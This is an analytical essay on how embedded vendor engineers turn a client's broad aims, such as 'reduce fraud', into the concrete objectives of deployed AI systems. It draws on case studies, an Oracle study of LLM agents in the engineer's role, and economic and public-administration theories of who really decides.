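# How embedded vendor engineers shape the goals that deployed AI systems are built to pursue

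## What embedded vendor engineers do and where an AI system's goals are set

An embedded engineer is a software engineer who is employed by a vendor, a company that sells software or AI models, and works inside a client organisation. The client is the agency or company that pays for the system and is publicly responsible for its use. The engineer sits with the client's staff, works out what they need, builds it on the client's data and often keeps it running afterwards. The industry calls the job forward-deployed engineer, or FDE.

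AI vendors took up the role because a capable model needs further work before it is useful to a client. Fore (2026) reports in *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* that companies that buy access to a model often struggle to connect it to their own data, older software and ways of working. The client usually starts with a broad request, and someone then has to decide exactly what the system will predict, what counts as a good answer and when it should act. Those choices determine what the system pursues, and the person who makes them may not work for the client.

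Palantir, an American maker of data-analysis software, created the role of forward-deployed engineer. Salesforce, which hires for the same job, says it dates to the early 2010s and that most of the first engineers worked in government agencies. Palantir called them "Deltas" and had more of them than ordinary software engineers until 2016, according to *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025). Bratton and McLaughlin point out in *Why Forward Deployed Engineers Are the Rage* that the military flavour of "forward-deployed" is deliberate. One former Palantir engineer told Orosz about working on the final assembly line at Airbus. But Palantir expects its engineers to spend only about a quarter of their time on site, so "embedded" can mean little more than a day a week in the building. Palantir still does government work, and Fore found it recruiting engineers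 for specific clients, including NATO and Norway.

A client working with an embedded vendor engineer does not automatically get a separate stage for evaluating design choices, as clients of consultants and buyers of finished software do. After a consultant gives advice, the client or another firm still has to build something from it, and the client's staff can dispute or reject the advice before then. A supplier of finished software makes its design choices before the sale, much the same ones for every buyer, so the client can compare the product with its rivals. With an embedded engineer, design choices come up one at a time during the work, and the engineer who first notices a question is often the one who writes the answer into the code. The engineer also keeps a tie to the vendor. Orosz describes engineers who alternate between client teams and the vendor's core product teams, and says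 many startups also use them to win customers.

In practice, the distinctions are blurry. LeadDev observes that the title is spreading faster than any clear definition of it, and Orosz (2026), in *The Pulse*, thinks the newest version of the job looks much like a consultant's. A job title is therefore poor evidence of who built what. OpenAI (2026) describes a typical engagement in which the engineers first assess where AI could help, choose a few workflows with the client's leaders, and then design, build, test and deploy the system inside the organisation.

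Investment in the role grew quickly in 2026. OpenAI launched its Deployment Company in May with more than $4 billion of initial investment and about 150 engineers and deployment specialists from Tomoro, a consulting firm it had agreed to buy. In July it agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, with hundreds more engineers, as Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models*. Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention* puts the commitments of four vendors between early May and mid-July at roughly $9 billion. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, by contrast plans to spend $100 million to train 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027, according to its *Claude Frontier Academy* (2026). These trainees are not embedded engineers in the strict sense, because they work for consultancies and clients rather than for Anthropic,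 as Millward (2026) explains in *Anthropic Invests $100M Into Frontier Deployed Engineer Residency*. Exponent's *What Is a Forward Deployed Engineer?* (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that postings for the role on the job site Indeed rose from 643 in April 2025 to 5,330 a year later. Some of that growth probably comes from relabelling existing jobs, since the title is used loosely.

### From "reduce fraud" to an objective

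Suppose the deputy director of an agency that pays housing and disability benefits wants to "reduce fraud", and an AI vendor sends three engineers. The deputy director is the sponsor, the person on the client's side who commissions the work and states the request.

A policy aim such as "reduce fraud" has to be turned into a target, a way of scoring, thresholds and instructions before a computer can run it. Together these make up the system's objective, which is what it actually works towards, whatever the stated aim. Somebody makes a choice at eight or more points between the aim and the objective.

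Detailed public records of such choices are rare. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides one for a more modest project, in which one engineer spent four months building a system that turns plain-language questions into database queries. The researchers, who work at the software company Oracle, used the project's records to list 17 requirements that the customer had settled and six decisions that it had left open. The customer was a team inside the same large enterprise, so commercial pressures between vendor and client were presumably weaker than usual. The researchers also tested whether AI agents could do the engineer's job, using a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to play the customer based on the lists.

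At the benefits agency, the engineers and the sponsor first choose a problem. Fraud might mean claimants who hide income, landlords who invent tenants, gangs who steal identities or staff who approve false claims. The team picks claimants who hide income, perhaps because the agency has ten years of data on claimants and almost none on landlords. But the amount of data on each group doesn't show where the agency loses the most money. The choice appears in a slide deck and in the contract's statement of work. Senior managers see both, so this is the easiest of the eight choices to contest, although the managers pick from a list that the vendor's engineers helped to draw up.

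Next the engineer must choose a target variable, the measurable quantity that the model learns to predict as a stand-in for what the client cares about. The agency's database has no column for fraud, but it does record convictions, which are few and slow to arrive, cases that investigators opened, which mostly reflect whom they already suspected, and recovered overpayments, which are plentiful. An engineer in a hurry chooses the recovered overpayments. Many of those came from honest mistakes on a long form, so the system will learn to flag people who make such mistakes. The engineer sets this target in one line of a training script. A caseworker who has closed such files would spot the problem at once, but caseworkers do not normally read training scripts, and the sponsor sees only a slide about a "fraud risk score".

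The data pipeline is the series of steps that select, clean, join and reshape the data before a model or a user sees it. Here the engineers decide how to match a claimant to a tax record, which years to keep and how to handle blanks. If the matching step treats two people with similar names as one, it can attribute one person's income to the other. These decisions are recorded in code and configuration, often as hundreds of small steps. The agency's own database staff are best placed to catch mistakes, if it still employs any and gives them time to look. A client that knows its data can also restrict how the engineer uses it. In the project that Liu and colleagues document, the requirements specified which example questions the engineer could train on and which were for evaluation only, and barred any use of the evaluation answers in training.

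Training requires a signal that marks some outputs as better than others. For a risk score, an engineer sets a weight in the code that determines how heavily the training procedure penalises a missed fraudster compared with a false accusation. For a language model that writes case summaries for investigators, the signal may come from a grader, a program (often a second language model) that scores each summary, and the team revises the system until the scores go up. If the grading prompt, which usually only the engineers read, awards points for "identifying indicators of fraud", the summaries will drift towards accusation.

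Outside engineers can also help most with graders. At the Spanish bank BBVA, staff had spent months on a tool for analysing credit risk before an OpenAI engineer showed them another way to build it, using AI agents to check the output of other agents. The bank's head of risk transformation said the tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by 赵 in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*. BBVA is a founding partner of OpenAI's Deployment Company, so its account is not neutral, but the gain is large and the bank's own team had not managed it alone. It is unclear what standard of correctness the 80% reflects, and a vendor that supplies the checking agents may also be supplying part of that standard.

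An acceptance test is the agreed set of measurements that a system must pass before it goes into use. In the Oracle case, the customer set three main targets. The system had to correctly answer at least 60% of the questions in a public benchmark called Spider, produce no more than ten failures on 100 real questions from users, and respond within 15 seconds in nine cases out of ten. Nobody had written correct answers for the 100 real questions, so on those the test checked only whether the database would accept the system's query, and a query that ran but fetched the wrong rows would pass.

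The customer had also not decided when the 15-second timer should start and stop. In one of the AI agents' attempts, the researchers left out the time the database took to run the query, and the system still missed the limit, at 16.2 seconds. Another attempt took 14.8 seconds and might well have failed if database time had been counted. Liu and colleagues write that customers often cannot settle such questions until they see results, so the engineer "proceeds with a best guess" and returns to the question if the results are disappointing. This is sensible engineering, but it means that a guess that produces good results is not revisited.

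The benefits agency's test might require that most of the cases the system ranks highest involved an overpayment in last year's data. The test would be in a spreadsheet or an annex to the contract, and the sponsor would sign it. The client can therefore see what the test includes, but would find it much harder to notice what it leaves out, such as a limit on how many blameless people get a letter.

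Then someone sets the threshold, the score above which the system flags a case or acts on it. A lower threshold brings in more money but also leads to more false accusations, and how to balance the two is as political a question as any in the project. Yet the threshold is a single number in a configuration file, which an engineer can change in a minute. Engineers often adjust it until the system flags about as many cases as the investigators can handle in a week. A change affects the investigators' workload and how many claimants receive letters, but neither group sees the number.

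If the system includes a language model, written instructions and permissions also shape what it does. An instruction such as "where the evidence is unclear, treat the income as undeclared" shifts the burden of proof onto the claimant. Unlike anything in the pipeline, instructions are in plain English, so any caseworker who was shown the prompt file could read it and object. Permissions determine whether the system may read medical notes, for example, or whether it may send a letter or suspend a payment without a person's approval. The agency's security staff can check these in the access settings. The Oracle customer had not decided whether the system's queries must be read-only, meaning unable to alter or delete records. In the simulated version of the project, an AI agent playing the engineer asked about this twice, got no decision, and listed the point as unresolved rather than taking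 silence for permission. The researchers then imposed their own provisional read-only rule so that work could continue.

The last choice is which measure managers see every month. If the dashboard shows money recovered, the agency's decision-makers will all know that figure, and few will ask how many payments the agency had to reinstate on appeal. The engineers also know the figure, and when they next adjust the threshold or the grader, they will do it in a way that raises the figure, so a reporting choice that nobody thought of as design becomes part of the system's objective.

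### Who decides, who answers, who could change it

A sponsor who attends every project meeting will see the choice of problem, the acceptance test and the monthly figures, but the target variable, pipeline, grader and threshold are in files that few people besides the engineers open. The claim that the vendor therefore runs the agency's fraud policy combines three questions that need separate evidence.

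One question is who decides. One person can have the right to make a decision while another effectively controls it (economists call these formal and real authority), so a signature on a document is weak evidence of who decided. It matters more whether the person who signed knew that there were alternatives. If a deputy director approves a "fraud risk score" without hearing that it could have been trained on convictions, someone else has made the choice between convictions and overpayments.

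The engineer did not necessarily take the decision away from anyone. The six decisions in the Oracle project were open because the customer had not made them. An engineer who sits with the client and asks where the timer stops, or whether the system may delete records, raises questions that a finished product's default settings would have settled without discussion. This is an argument for embedding engineers, and it is strongest when the engineer writes down the open questions and labels the interim answers as interim, as the Oracle researchers did, so that the client can at least find them later.

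Written requirements can also omit or misstate what the client said. When Liu and colleagues tested 15 AI models in the engineer's role, the simulated customer disclosed 4,122 facts over 450 conversations, and 874 of them, about a fifth, never reached the written requirements correctly. One model recorded most of what it needed but left out the limits on response time. The count is rough, because another AI model did the labelling and a human reviewer disagreed with a fair share of its labels in a small check. The study does not measure how often human engineers make these errors, but it does show that a requirement the client states clearly may still not govern what gets built.

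The second question is who answers for the decision. When a claimant appeals against a suspended payment, the agency must defend the suspension, regardless of who picked the target variable. The vendor answers to the agency under the contract, and the individual engineer may have moved on to another client. A contract can clearly specify who is accountable and still leave it unclear who chose overpayments as the target.

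The third is who could change the decision later. Client capability is the client's own ability to specify, inspect, change and replace a system. An agency can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, it may be able to ask for a different threshold but have nobody who could find out what the score measures. Vendor lock-in is a client's inability to change supplier without prohibitive cost or loss of function. Weak capability makes lock-in more likely, but either can occur alone. An agency with excellent engineers can still be locked in if the contract lets the vendor keep the pipeline code, and an agency that owns all its code may employ no one who understands it.

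Embedding engineers could strengthen or weaken a client's own technical capability. Staff who spend a year working beside a good engineer may learn to run the system themselves, or they may come to rely on the engineer. Anthropic's academy, which trains some clients' own employees, should raise those clients' capability. Because it trains them to deploy Claude, it may also make switching away from Claude harder.

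## Theories of who really decides when the vendor knows more

The deputy director of the benefits agency approved a "fraud risk score", but an engineer built it to predict recovered overpayments. Economists, lawyers and scholars of public administration have each explained how people without the authority to make a decision can end up making it. None of them studied embedded engineers, so their theories' predictions about these engineers still need testing.

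### Approving what one cannot check

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how the person with the right to decide (formal authority) can differ from the person who effectively decides (real authority). In its model, a principal holds the right to decide, and an agent investigates the options and recommends one. Aghion and Tirole mostly had bosses and subordinates in mind, but a client and an embedded engineer fit the roles fairly well. The options look identical until someone investigates, and at least one is so bad that nobody wants to choose blindly. The client learns what each option would bring with probability E, and the engineer with probability e. Either can raise their own probability by putting more effort into investigating.

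A client that has learned the answer picks its favourite option and can ignore the engineer. Otherwise, it accepts the engineer's recommendation, since the alternative is to do nothing or to guess. The engineer therefore decides when only the engineer knows the answer, which happens with probability (1−E)e, where E is the client's probability of learning the answer and e is the engineer's. If e is 0.9 and E is 0.6, the engineer decides 36% of the time. If E falls to 0.2, perhaps because the agency's two best analysts have left, the engineer decides 72% of the time, even though the contract and the organisation chart haven't changed.

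How much this matters to the client depends on how closely the two parties' interests match. Aghion and Tirole measure the match with a congruence parameter, α, the fraction of its best possible gain that the client can expect when the engineer chooses. If the best gain is B, the client expects EB + (1−E)eαB, before the cost of its own investigation. The table sets B at 100.

| With e = 0.9 | E = 0.6 | E = 0.2 |
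|---|---|---|
| Client decides | 60% | 20% |
| Engineer decides | 36% | 72% |
| Nothing goes ahead | 4% | 8% |
| Client's expected gain, α = 0.8 | 88.8 | 77.6 |
| Client's expected gain, α = 0.3 | 70.8 | 41.6 |
| Client's expected gain with no engineer | 60 | 20 |

A client that doesn't know the answer gains by deferring whenever α is above zero. With α at 0.8, the engineer's choices add 57.6 to the poorly informed client's expected gain and only 28.8 to the better informed client's, so the client that gives up the most control also benefits most from the engineer. Deferring hurts the client only if the engineer's preferred options would, on average, leave it worse off than having no system. The basic model excludes that case, but Aghion and Tirole mention it as a reason for a principal to keep the formal right to decide.

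Hiring its own experts can leave a client with a well-matched vendor worse off, because in the model the engineer searches less hard for good options when the client will probably choose for itself. If the engineer kept working just as hard, raising E from 0.2 to 0.6 would be worth 11.2 to the client when α is 0.8 and 29.2 when α is 0.3. Suppose instead that e falls in proportion to the chance that the client doesn't know the answer, so that it halves from 0.9 to 0.45. With α at 0.8, the client's expected gain then drops from 77.6 to 74.4, even before it pays its experts. With α at 0.3, the gain still rises, from 41.6 to 65.4, so a client with a badly matched vendor still needs to supervise it closely.

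In the same model, an engineer who teaches the client makes it more likely that the client will choose for itself. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate gains from sharing what they know only if the superior's favourite option would give them more than a fraction e of the benefit they would get from their own favourite, where e is the probability that the subordinate knows the answer. An engineer who knows the answer nine times in ten therefore has little reason to teach a client whose preferences differ much from the engineer's own. If the client gave up the right to decide, the engineer would lose nothing by explaining.

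The engineer's real authority also grows when the client is overloaded or faces an urgent deadline, because the client then checks less. Paying the engineer by results has a similar effect, since the engineer looks harder for a proposal and the client has less reason to check it. A deputy director with a dozen projects, a launch date set by a minister and a vendor on a performance contract would check very little.

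The model is less reassuring than it looks because it assumes the principal knows there is a choice to make and accepts advice on purpose. The deputy director never heard that the score could have been trained on convictions, and so could not judge whether deferring was wise. The theory would be hard to defend if agencies with skilled data scientists accepted engineers' choices as often as agencies with none, even where the vendor's interests plainly differed from the agency's.

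### What the vendor is paid for and what it may change

A well-meaning engineer with no stake in which option wins can still distort an objective if only part of the work is measurable. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, introduce the problem with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests missed, such as curiosity and creative thinking. The opponents could well be right, because pay affects how people divide their attention among tasks as well as how hard they work.

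Holmstrom and Milgrom prove an extreme version of this for a contractor remodelling a house. The owner can check whether the work finishes on time but can't measure how carefully it is done, and the job is worthless without some care. The best contract then pays a flat fee with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. For a flat fee, the contractor will willingly do a certain amount of work and doesn't care how it is divided, so the owner can ask for both speed and care. With a bonus for speed, every hour spent on care costs the contractor money, so all the hours go to speed. The result is this extreme because, in the model, an hour of one task is a perfect substitute for an hour of the other.

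This applies to embedded engineers most directly in acceptance tests. In the Oracle project that Liu and colleagues recorded, a query on the 100 real user questions could pass even if it fetched the wrong rows. If a vendor's payment depended on such a test, its engineers would have good reason to make queries run and much less reason to check the rows. At the benefits agency, tying payment to money recovered would pull effort away from finding out how many blameless people receive letters.

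The distortion shrinks or reverses when work on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier. For example, an engineer who cleans up the agency's claimant records may raise the test score and also stop the system confusing two people with similar names. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows for this, and in that case rewarding the measured task more strongly is the right policy. So under the theory targets don't always do harm, and applying it requires knowing which tasks compete for the engineer's time.

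Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and hard-to-measure tasks to another. An agency could pay the vendor according to the speed it achieves and leave the problem of false accusations to salaried staff. They also find that an employer should restrict outside work most tightly when the main job is hard to measure, which is relevant to engineers who divide their time between a client and the vendor's own product. It would count against their theory if unmeasured qualities held up just as well after a client tied payment to a narrow test, even though the tasks competed for time.

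Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, assume that clients can't solve the problem by writing a better contract, because nobody can list in advance everything that will matter. It then matters who has residual control rights, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract doesn't settle. Their main application is private prisons, where an operator could save money by hiring cheaper guards without breaking the contract. They compare a private contractor, who can make such a change alone, with a government employee, who needs approval.

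Suppose, to take an invented example, that an engineer could spend $30,000 worth of effort on a way to skip manual checks of matched names. Skipping them would save the vendor $100,000 and do $80,000 of damage to the quality of the service. The vendor would come out $70,000 ahead, but everyone together would be $10,000 worse off. An employee would have to bring the idea to the agency, which would gain only $20,000 on net. Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split any gain equally, so the employee could get at most $10,000 and wouldn't put in $30,000 worth of effort.

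Suppose an improvement in the matching would be worth $100,000 after running costs and take $40,000 worth of effort to devise. A contractor can bargain for half the value, $50,000, and does the work. If the agency could get half the value without the employee who devised the improvement, the employee would be bargaining over only the other $50,000. The employee would get $25,000, less than the effort is worth, so the improvement never happens. In the full model, contracting out always lowers costs, but quality may go up or down. Private provision is clearly better when cost-cutting does little harm to quality, and public provision is clearly better when cost-cutting does a lot of harm and either quality improvements matter little or public employees have good incentives to make them.

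Control is often split when vendor engineers are embedded with a client. The client owns the data and the building, while the engineers can change the code. Hart and colleagues note that the right to operate a facility may matter more than owning it, so the contract term to check is whether the vendor can alter the data pipeline without the client's approval. Their theory also assumes that the contractor keeps whatever it saves, which fits a fixed-price contract much better than an hourly one. Competition protects buyers if they can judge quality and switch vendors, but lock-in removes that protection. The theory predicts more shortcuts and more improvements where the vendor controls changes. If requiring client approval made no difference to either, the theory would be of little use in explaining this kind of work.

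### From caseworkers to designers

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, use the history of Dutch student grants over several decades to explain why a choice about thresholds should count as policy, which incentives and contracts do not explain. Officials once decided each case themselves and had a great deal of freedom. A head of department saw one student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for their own education. Officials gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes.

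Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, so the officials' freedom shrank year by year. By the early 1980s they were still formally responsible for each decision, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis found a similar change in Dutch speeding fines, where cameras and a central collection agency replaced the judgement of police officers and prosecutors in most cases.

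In "From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies", Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argue that discretion had moved to the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, who had to settle what vague terms in the law meant before a computer could apply them. For example, designers built their reading of the rules on students' travel expenses into the grant system, and an administrative court later rejected it. A judge can check such a reading against the statute, but would find it much harder to check a threshold that an engineer adjusted to suit investigators' workload.

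Bovens and Zouridis limit their claim to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under legal rules, and they leave open whether it extends to teaching, nursing or policing. A benefits agency fits those limits. Their designers worked for the agency, however, so the theory gives no reason to think a vendor's engineer would choose differently from a civil servant. It predicts that caseworkers lose discretion whoever employs the designers. If caseworkers regularly overrode a system's recommendations and their overrides stood, that would be evidence against the theory.

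Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue in *Procurement as Policy* that American agencies make policy when they buy machine-learning systems designed by vendors, but treat the purchase like any other. Under administrative law, a policy decision should rest on reasons, facts and expertise, and be open to public involvement. Purchasing rules are meant to secure things like a good price and fair bidding, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge the outcome. A vendor can therefore write a policy choice into software without anyone giving the public justification an agency would need to put the same choice in a regulation.

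Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is the sentencing of Eric Loomis in Wisconsin, where the court used COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk that someone will reoffend. Loomis objected, among other things, to how the program took account of gender. When the case reached the US Supreme Court in 2017, the federal government conceded that using gender in such assessments raised "a serious constitutional question", but advised the Court not to hear the case, partly because it was unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender. The Supreme Court declined to hear it. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that Wisconsin had ever deliberated about how the program should treat gender, and conclude that the state left that decision to the vendor.

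Wisconsin hadn't tested whether COMPAS's predictions held for its own population, although a report to the state had stressed the need to. Recidivism tools such as COMPAS use re-arrest as a stand-in for reoffending because no one can observe every crime. Police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same behaviour, so using re-arrest as the target variable carries that difference into the scores. The Wisconsin Supreme Court still allowed judges to use the scores, with written warnings about these limits.

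A case closer to the benefits agency concerns food stamps, the American programme that helps poor households buy groceries. In 2002 the Department of Agriculture barred several shops that served East African Muslims, after its fraud-detection system flagged card transactions that were minutes apart, for even-dollar amounts or unusually large. A reporter found that the customers often shopped in groups, bought a lot at once because they had little access to transport, and ordered halal meat by the dollar. Mulligan and Bamberger treat the use of one model of normal shopping for everybody as a policy choice, which seems right.

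Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman overstate the case when they write that governments "play no role in setting important policy". Their own evidence includes a counterexample. They asked 42 agencies in 23 states for records about six algorithmic programs, and one of them, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, supplied both the algorithm and substantial detail about its development. Most of the others couldn't say what problem the model was meant to address. This is strong evidence that records are missing, but somewhat weaker evidence that nobody in those agencies thought about the choices.

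Mulligan and Bamberger would require a public process only for design choices that limit what the agency can decide later and have legal consequences, according to The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis*. A fraud score's target variable would probably qualify, unlike the colour of its dashboard. Embedded engineers could make this standard easier to meet, because they work in the agency's own offices, where officials could take part in the choices and write down their reasons. They could also make it harder, because they make those choices after the contract is signed, when purchasing staff have moved on. The argument would be much weaker if agencies with embedded engineers could usually produce a record, from before launch, of the targets they considered and why they rejected some of them.

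The broadest of these theories, the "consultocracy" thesis, holds that unelected consultants have come to govern alongside officials. Christopher Hood and Michael Jackson coined the word in 1991, and Gunter (2014), in *Consultants still playing a big role in government*, applies it to British public services. Ylönen and Kuusela (2019), in *Consultocracy and its discontents*, argue that reliance on consultants turns public knowledge into private property and leaves governments dependent on whoever holds it. They say it also erodes staff's unwritten know-how, weakens accountability and encourages officials to focus on means at the expense of ends.

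American purchasing policy suggests a plausible mechanism for the dependence claim, since an agency that always buys its digital tools has little chance to learn to build them. In *Provisioning Digital Tools and Systems for Government Use*, Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues (2024) trace a preference for private suppliers back to 1979 and warn that current arrangements increase the risk of lock-in. But they also report that larger agencies are increasingly hiring their own technologists, which one would not expect from the consultocracy thesis.

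A simpler objection to the thesis is that greater use of consultants doesn't show that they have more control, because officials also hire them to organise public consultations or to lend weight to a decision already made. To show dependence, researchers would need evidence that clients lose skills after hiring consultants and then hire them again whatever the results, which takes years of spending records.

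### When the engineer understands the problem better

The most valuable thing an engineer provides may be a departure from what the sponsor asked for, yet these theories encourage suspicion of any such departure. Suppose the deputy director asks for a model that flags claimants who hide income. After two weeks beside the caseworkers, an engineer discovers that most overpayments come from one badly worded question about irregular earnings. A system that catches the mistake while people fill in the form would serve the public better than the requested model, because it would save more money without anyone being accused of hiding income.

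The sponsor's request only approximates the public aim, sometimes poorly. Sponsors may want a figure for the minister or a project that finishes before they change jobs. Hart and colleagues consider politicians who keep services in-house to please public-sector unions, and others who privatise to collect bribes. An engineer who has worked for six other benefits agencies may know which approaches failed there, which the client cannot learn alone. The Dutch officials who judged students by their cars and their sewing show that discretion close to the citizen could be arbitrary. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in comparable agencies that found decisions were legally sounder when expert systems fully supported them.

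The economic models support this argument more than critics of outsourcing imply when they cite them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the client benefits when an engineer chooses for it, as long as their interests overlap at all, and heavy supervision can discourage the engineer from doing the research that would reveal a badly worded question. In Hart and colleagues' model, the contractor's incentive to improve quality is at least as strong as an employee's, and usually stronger. On this view, a client that insists on deciding everything itself will get a system that follows its request but doesn't meet its needs.

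A sceptic might concede all this and still object that an engineer whose employer sells AI systems may lean towards problems that AI systems solve. A model that scores claimants brings the vendor years of revenue, while a reworded question on a form brings it almost nothing. If the argument for trusting the specialist is right, engineers should fairly often recommend a smaller system than the client asked for, or none, and outsiders can check whether they do. It also matters whether the sponsor understood the new problem and agreed to it. Explaining the badly worded question raises the client's E, whereas quietly changing the target variable relies on E being low.

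### Where the predictions differ

Many observations fit all of these theories, so the most useful evidence comes from changes for which they predict different results. Suppose the benefits agency hires two data scientists who can read the training script. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that choices will move towards what the agency wants and that the vendor's engineers will propose less. Bovens and Zouridis would expect the data scientists to become designers themselves and caseworkers to be no better off. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts little change in the engineers' effort unless the new staff start measuring something nobody measured before.

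Suppose the agency ties part of the vendor's payment to how few claimants are wrongly accused. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that the vendor will put more effort into avoiding false accusations and less into whatever is still unmeasured. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that the agency will also relax its own checks because it trusts the new incentive, leaving the engineers with more real authority than before.

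The theories differ most over a rule that the client must approve every change to the pipeline. Under Hart and colleagues' model, the rule would reduce both harmful shortcuts and improvements. Under Aghion and Tirole's model, it would have very little effect if the person approving a change can't judge it. Mulligan and Bamberger's argument implies that approval is worth having only if it comes with reasons that outsiders can examine.

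Testing these theories requires a measure of real authority, which Aghion and Tirole admit is hard to find. They suggest using questionnaires, checking who benefits from decisions, and counting how often superiors overrule subordinates. This count can mislead, because people stop proposing things they expect the boss to refuse. A deputy director who never overrules the engineers may be unable to judge their proposals, or the engineers may have learned what the deputy director will accept. Distinguishing these cases requires early drafts, meeting notes or interviews that show which options the engineers dropped before anyone at the agency saw them.

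## What vendors say about the job

Job advertisements, interviews and memoirs show what vendors want their engineers to do, though they rarely reveal which options an engineer dropped. The people behind them want to recruit staff or win clients, and some former employees still hold shares. Their praise for the job is therefore weak evidence, but they had no obvious reason to invent the admissions they make, so those deserve more weight.

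### How OpenAI divides up the work

OpenAI has advertised for engineers to embed with American defence, intelligence and other federal agencies, at $145,800 to $280,000 a year plus equity. The advertisement, *Forward Deployed Engineer, Gov*, warns applicants that "ambiguity is the default". OpenAI expects the engineers to map the agencies' problems, scope the work, decide its order and take responsibility for technical delivery from the first prototype to stable production, making "trade-offs between scope, speed, and quality" as they go.

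Such trade-offs can change what a system does to people. If the benefits agency's launch is a week away and nobody has tested the name-matching step, the engineers can delay or go ahead. Their choice affects how many innocent people receive letters, though they would call it a scheduling decision.

OpenAI doesn't say in its advertisement who approves the target variable, the threshold or the acceptance test. That omission alone proves little, since the client's rights belong in a contract. The company's criteria for applicants are more informative. It wants people who "make fast, sound decisions under pressure" and communicate clearly with non-technical colleagues, and it doesn't list getting the client's agreement among the duties. An earlier OpenAI advertisement, which Orosz quotes, described a slightly more collaborative job in which engineers "co-develop solutions" with customers.

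OpenAI is more explicit about sharing decisions in its description of the Deployment Company's typical engagement. The client's leaders and operating teams both help select the workflows, which is a real safeguard if caseworkers are included. But the opening diagnostic is meant to find "where AI can create the most value", so it is unlikely to lead to a fix that doesn't need AI, such as rewording a confusing question on a form.

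| Decision | OpenAI's government advertisement | OpenAI's Deployment Company |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the problem | Engineer | Opening diagnostic |
| Choosing what to build | Engineer scopes and sequences | Vendor and client together |
| Trading scope against speed and quality | Engineer | No mention |
| Building the system | Engineer | Engineers, who also test it |
| Setting the target variable and threshold | No mention | No mention |
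| Signing off the acceptance test | No mention | No mention |

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has come closer to discussing the last two rows. On an earnings call in August 2026, he said that a benchmark made for one customer "defines what 'better' means on your terms" and that everything is then optimised against it. *Palantir CEO Alex Karp Declares War on AI Labs* (Evans, 2026) quotes him as adding that because the benchmark is the customer's, the trade-offs are too. This describes an objective well, and Sankar says it belongs to the client.

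A client can own a benchmark that a vendor's engineer wrote and that nobody at the client has read closely. Summify's *How Palantir Scaled*, a summary of a podcast with Palantir's chief architect, says embedded engineers have authority over what to build and how to test it. The summary is machine-written, so its wording is only weak evidence that the engineers write the tests.

### Why Palantir distrusted the specification

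Palantir divided its field staff into people who found the problem and people who built the solution. According to the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal (2026), which drew on an interview with former Palantir executive Bob McGrew and on Palantir's blog, an "Echo" team picked a first use case that would matter to senior leaders. The team also secured an executive sponsor and shaped a demonstration to "create desire and buy-in". "Delta" engineers then quickly wrote rough code to prove that the idea worked.

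If this account is right, the vendor helps shape the sponsor's request. The deputy director might want a fraud score because an Echo team had already shown the agency one.

Palantir had reasons for not simply asking clients what they wanted. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar*, Sankar recalls that the company designed its original product for clients whose data was already joined up. Clients all claimed that theirs was, but it turned out to be "a complete mess". His account is fairly believable because he is also describing Palantir's own mistake. A client that is wrong about its data can't write a sound specification for a model that learns from that data.

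Judelson (2023), in *The unconventional Palantir principles that catalyzed a generation of startups*, adds that clients often can't yet picture how they will work with a new technology, so embedded staff set the first patterns of use. Judelson once led product development for Gotham, Palantir's platform for defence and intelligence. In *Reflections on Palantir*, a former engineer describes the usual "list of requirements" as a simplified version of what people on site know but never write down. The VC Corner's *Alex Karp* paraphrases Palantir's chief executive as apparently going further and wanting to build what clients ought to want, even if they don't ask for it.

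Karp's position needs a much stronger defence than Sankar's, because an engineer who decides what an agency ought to want replaces its aim, which the agency may have chosen because a law requires it. Discovering that the agency's records are messy only corrects a factual belief, and the agency can still pursue whatever it wanted before.

At Airbus, by contrast, the client's chief executive set the goal, which was to build more A350 airliners. The former engineer moved to Toulouse for a year and worked in the factory four days a week, and the engineers learned there how to meet that goal. The software they built put work orders, missing parts and quality problems in one place, so that teams could see what others were doing.

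Yet an engineer can have too little independence from a sponsor at the top of an organisation, as well as too much. *Reflections on Palantir* concedes, when discussing work for agencies such as the police and immigration enforcement, that a policy of helping most institutions can justify "doing whatever the power structure wants". Orosz similarly criticises Google's version of the role, reading its promise of "white glove" service as an instruction never to refuse a customer's suggestion.

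The client's own specialists may be the ones who lose influence. Palantir's engineers had to negotiate for data with the teams that controlled it. The former engineer describes many of those teams as gatekeepers protecting their reason to exist, though some had genuine security concerns. The negotiations sometimes took up nearly all of an 8-to-12-week pilot, and the engineers scrambled in the final week for something to demonstrate. At the benefits agency, the teams that slow the project down would include the database staff best placed to catch its mistakes.

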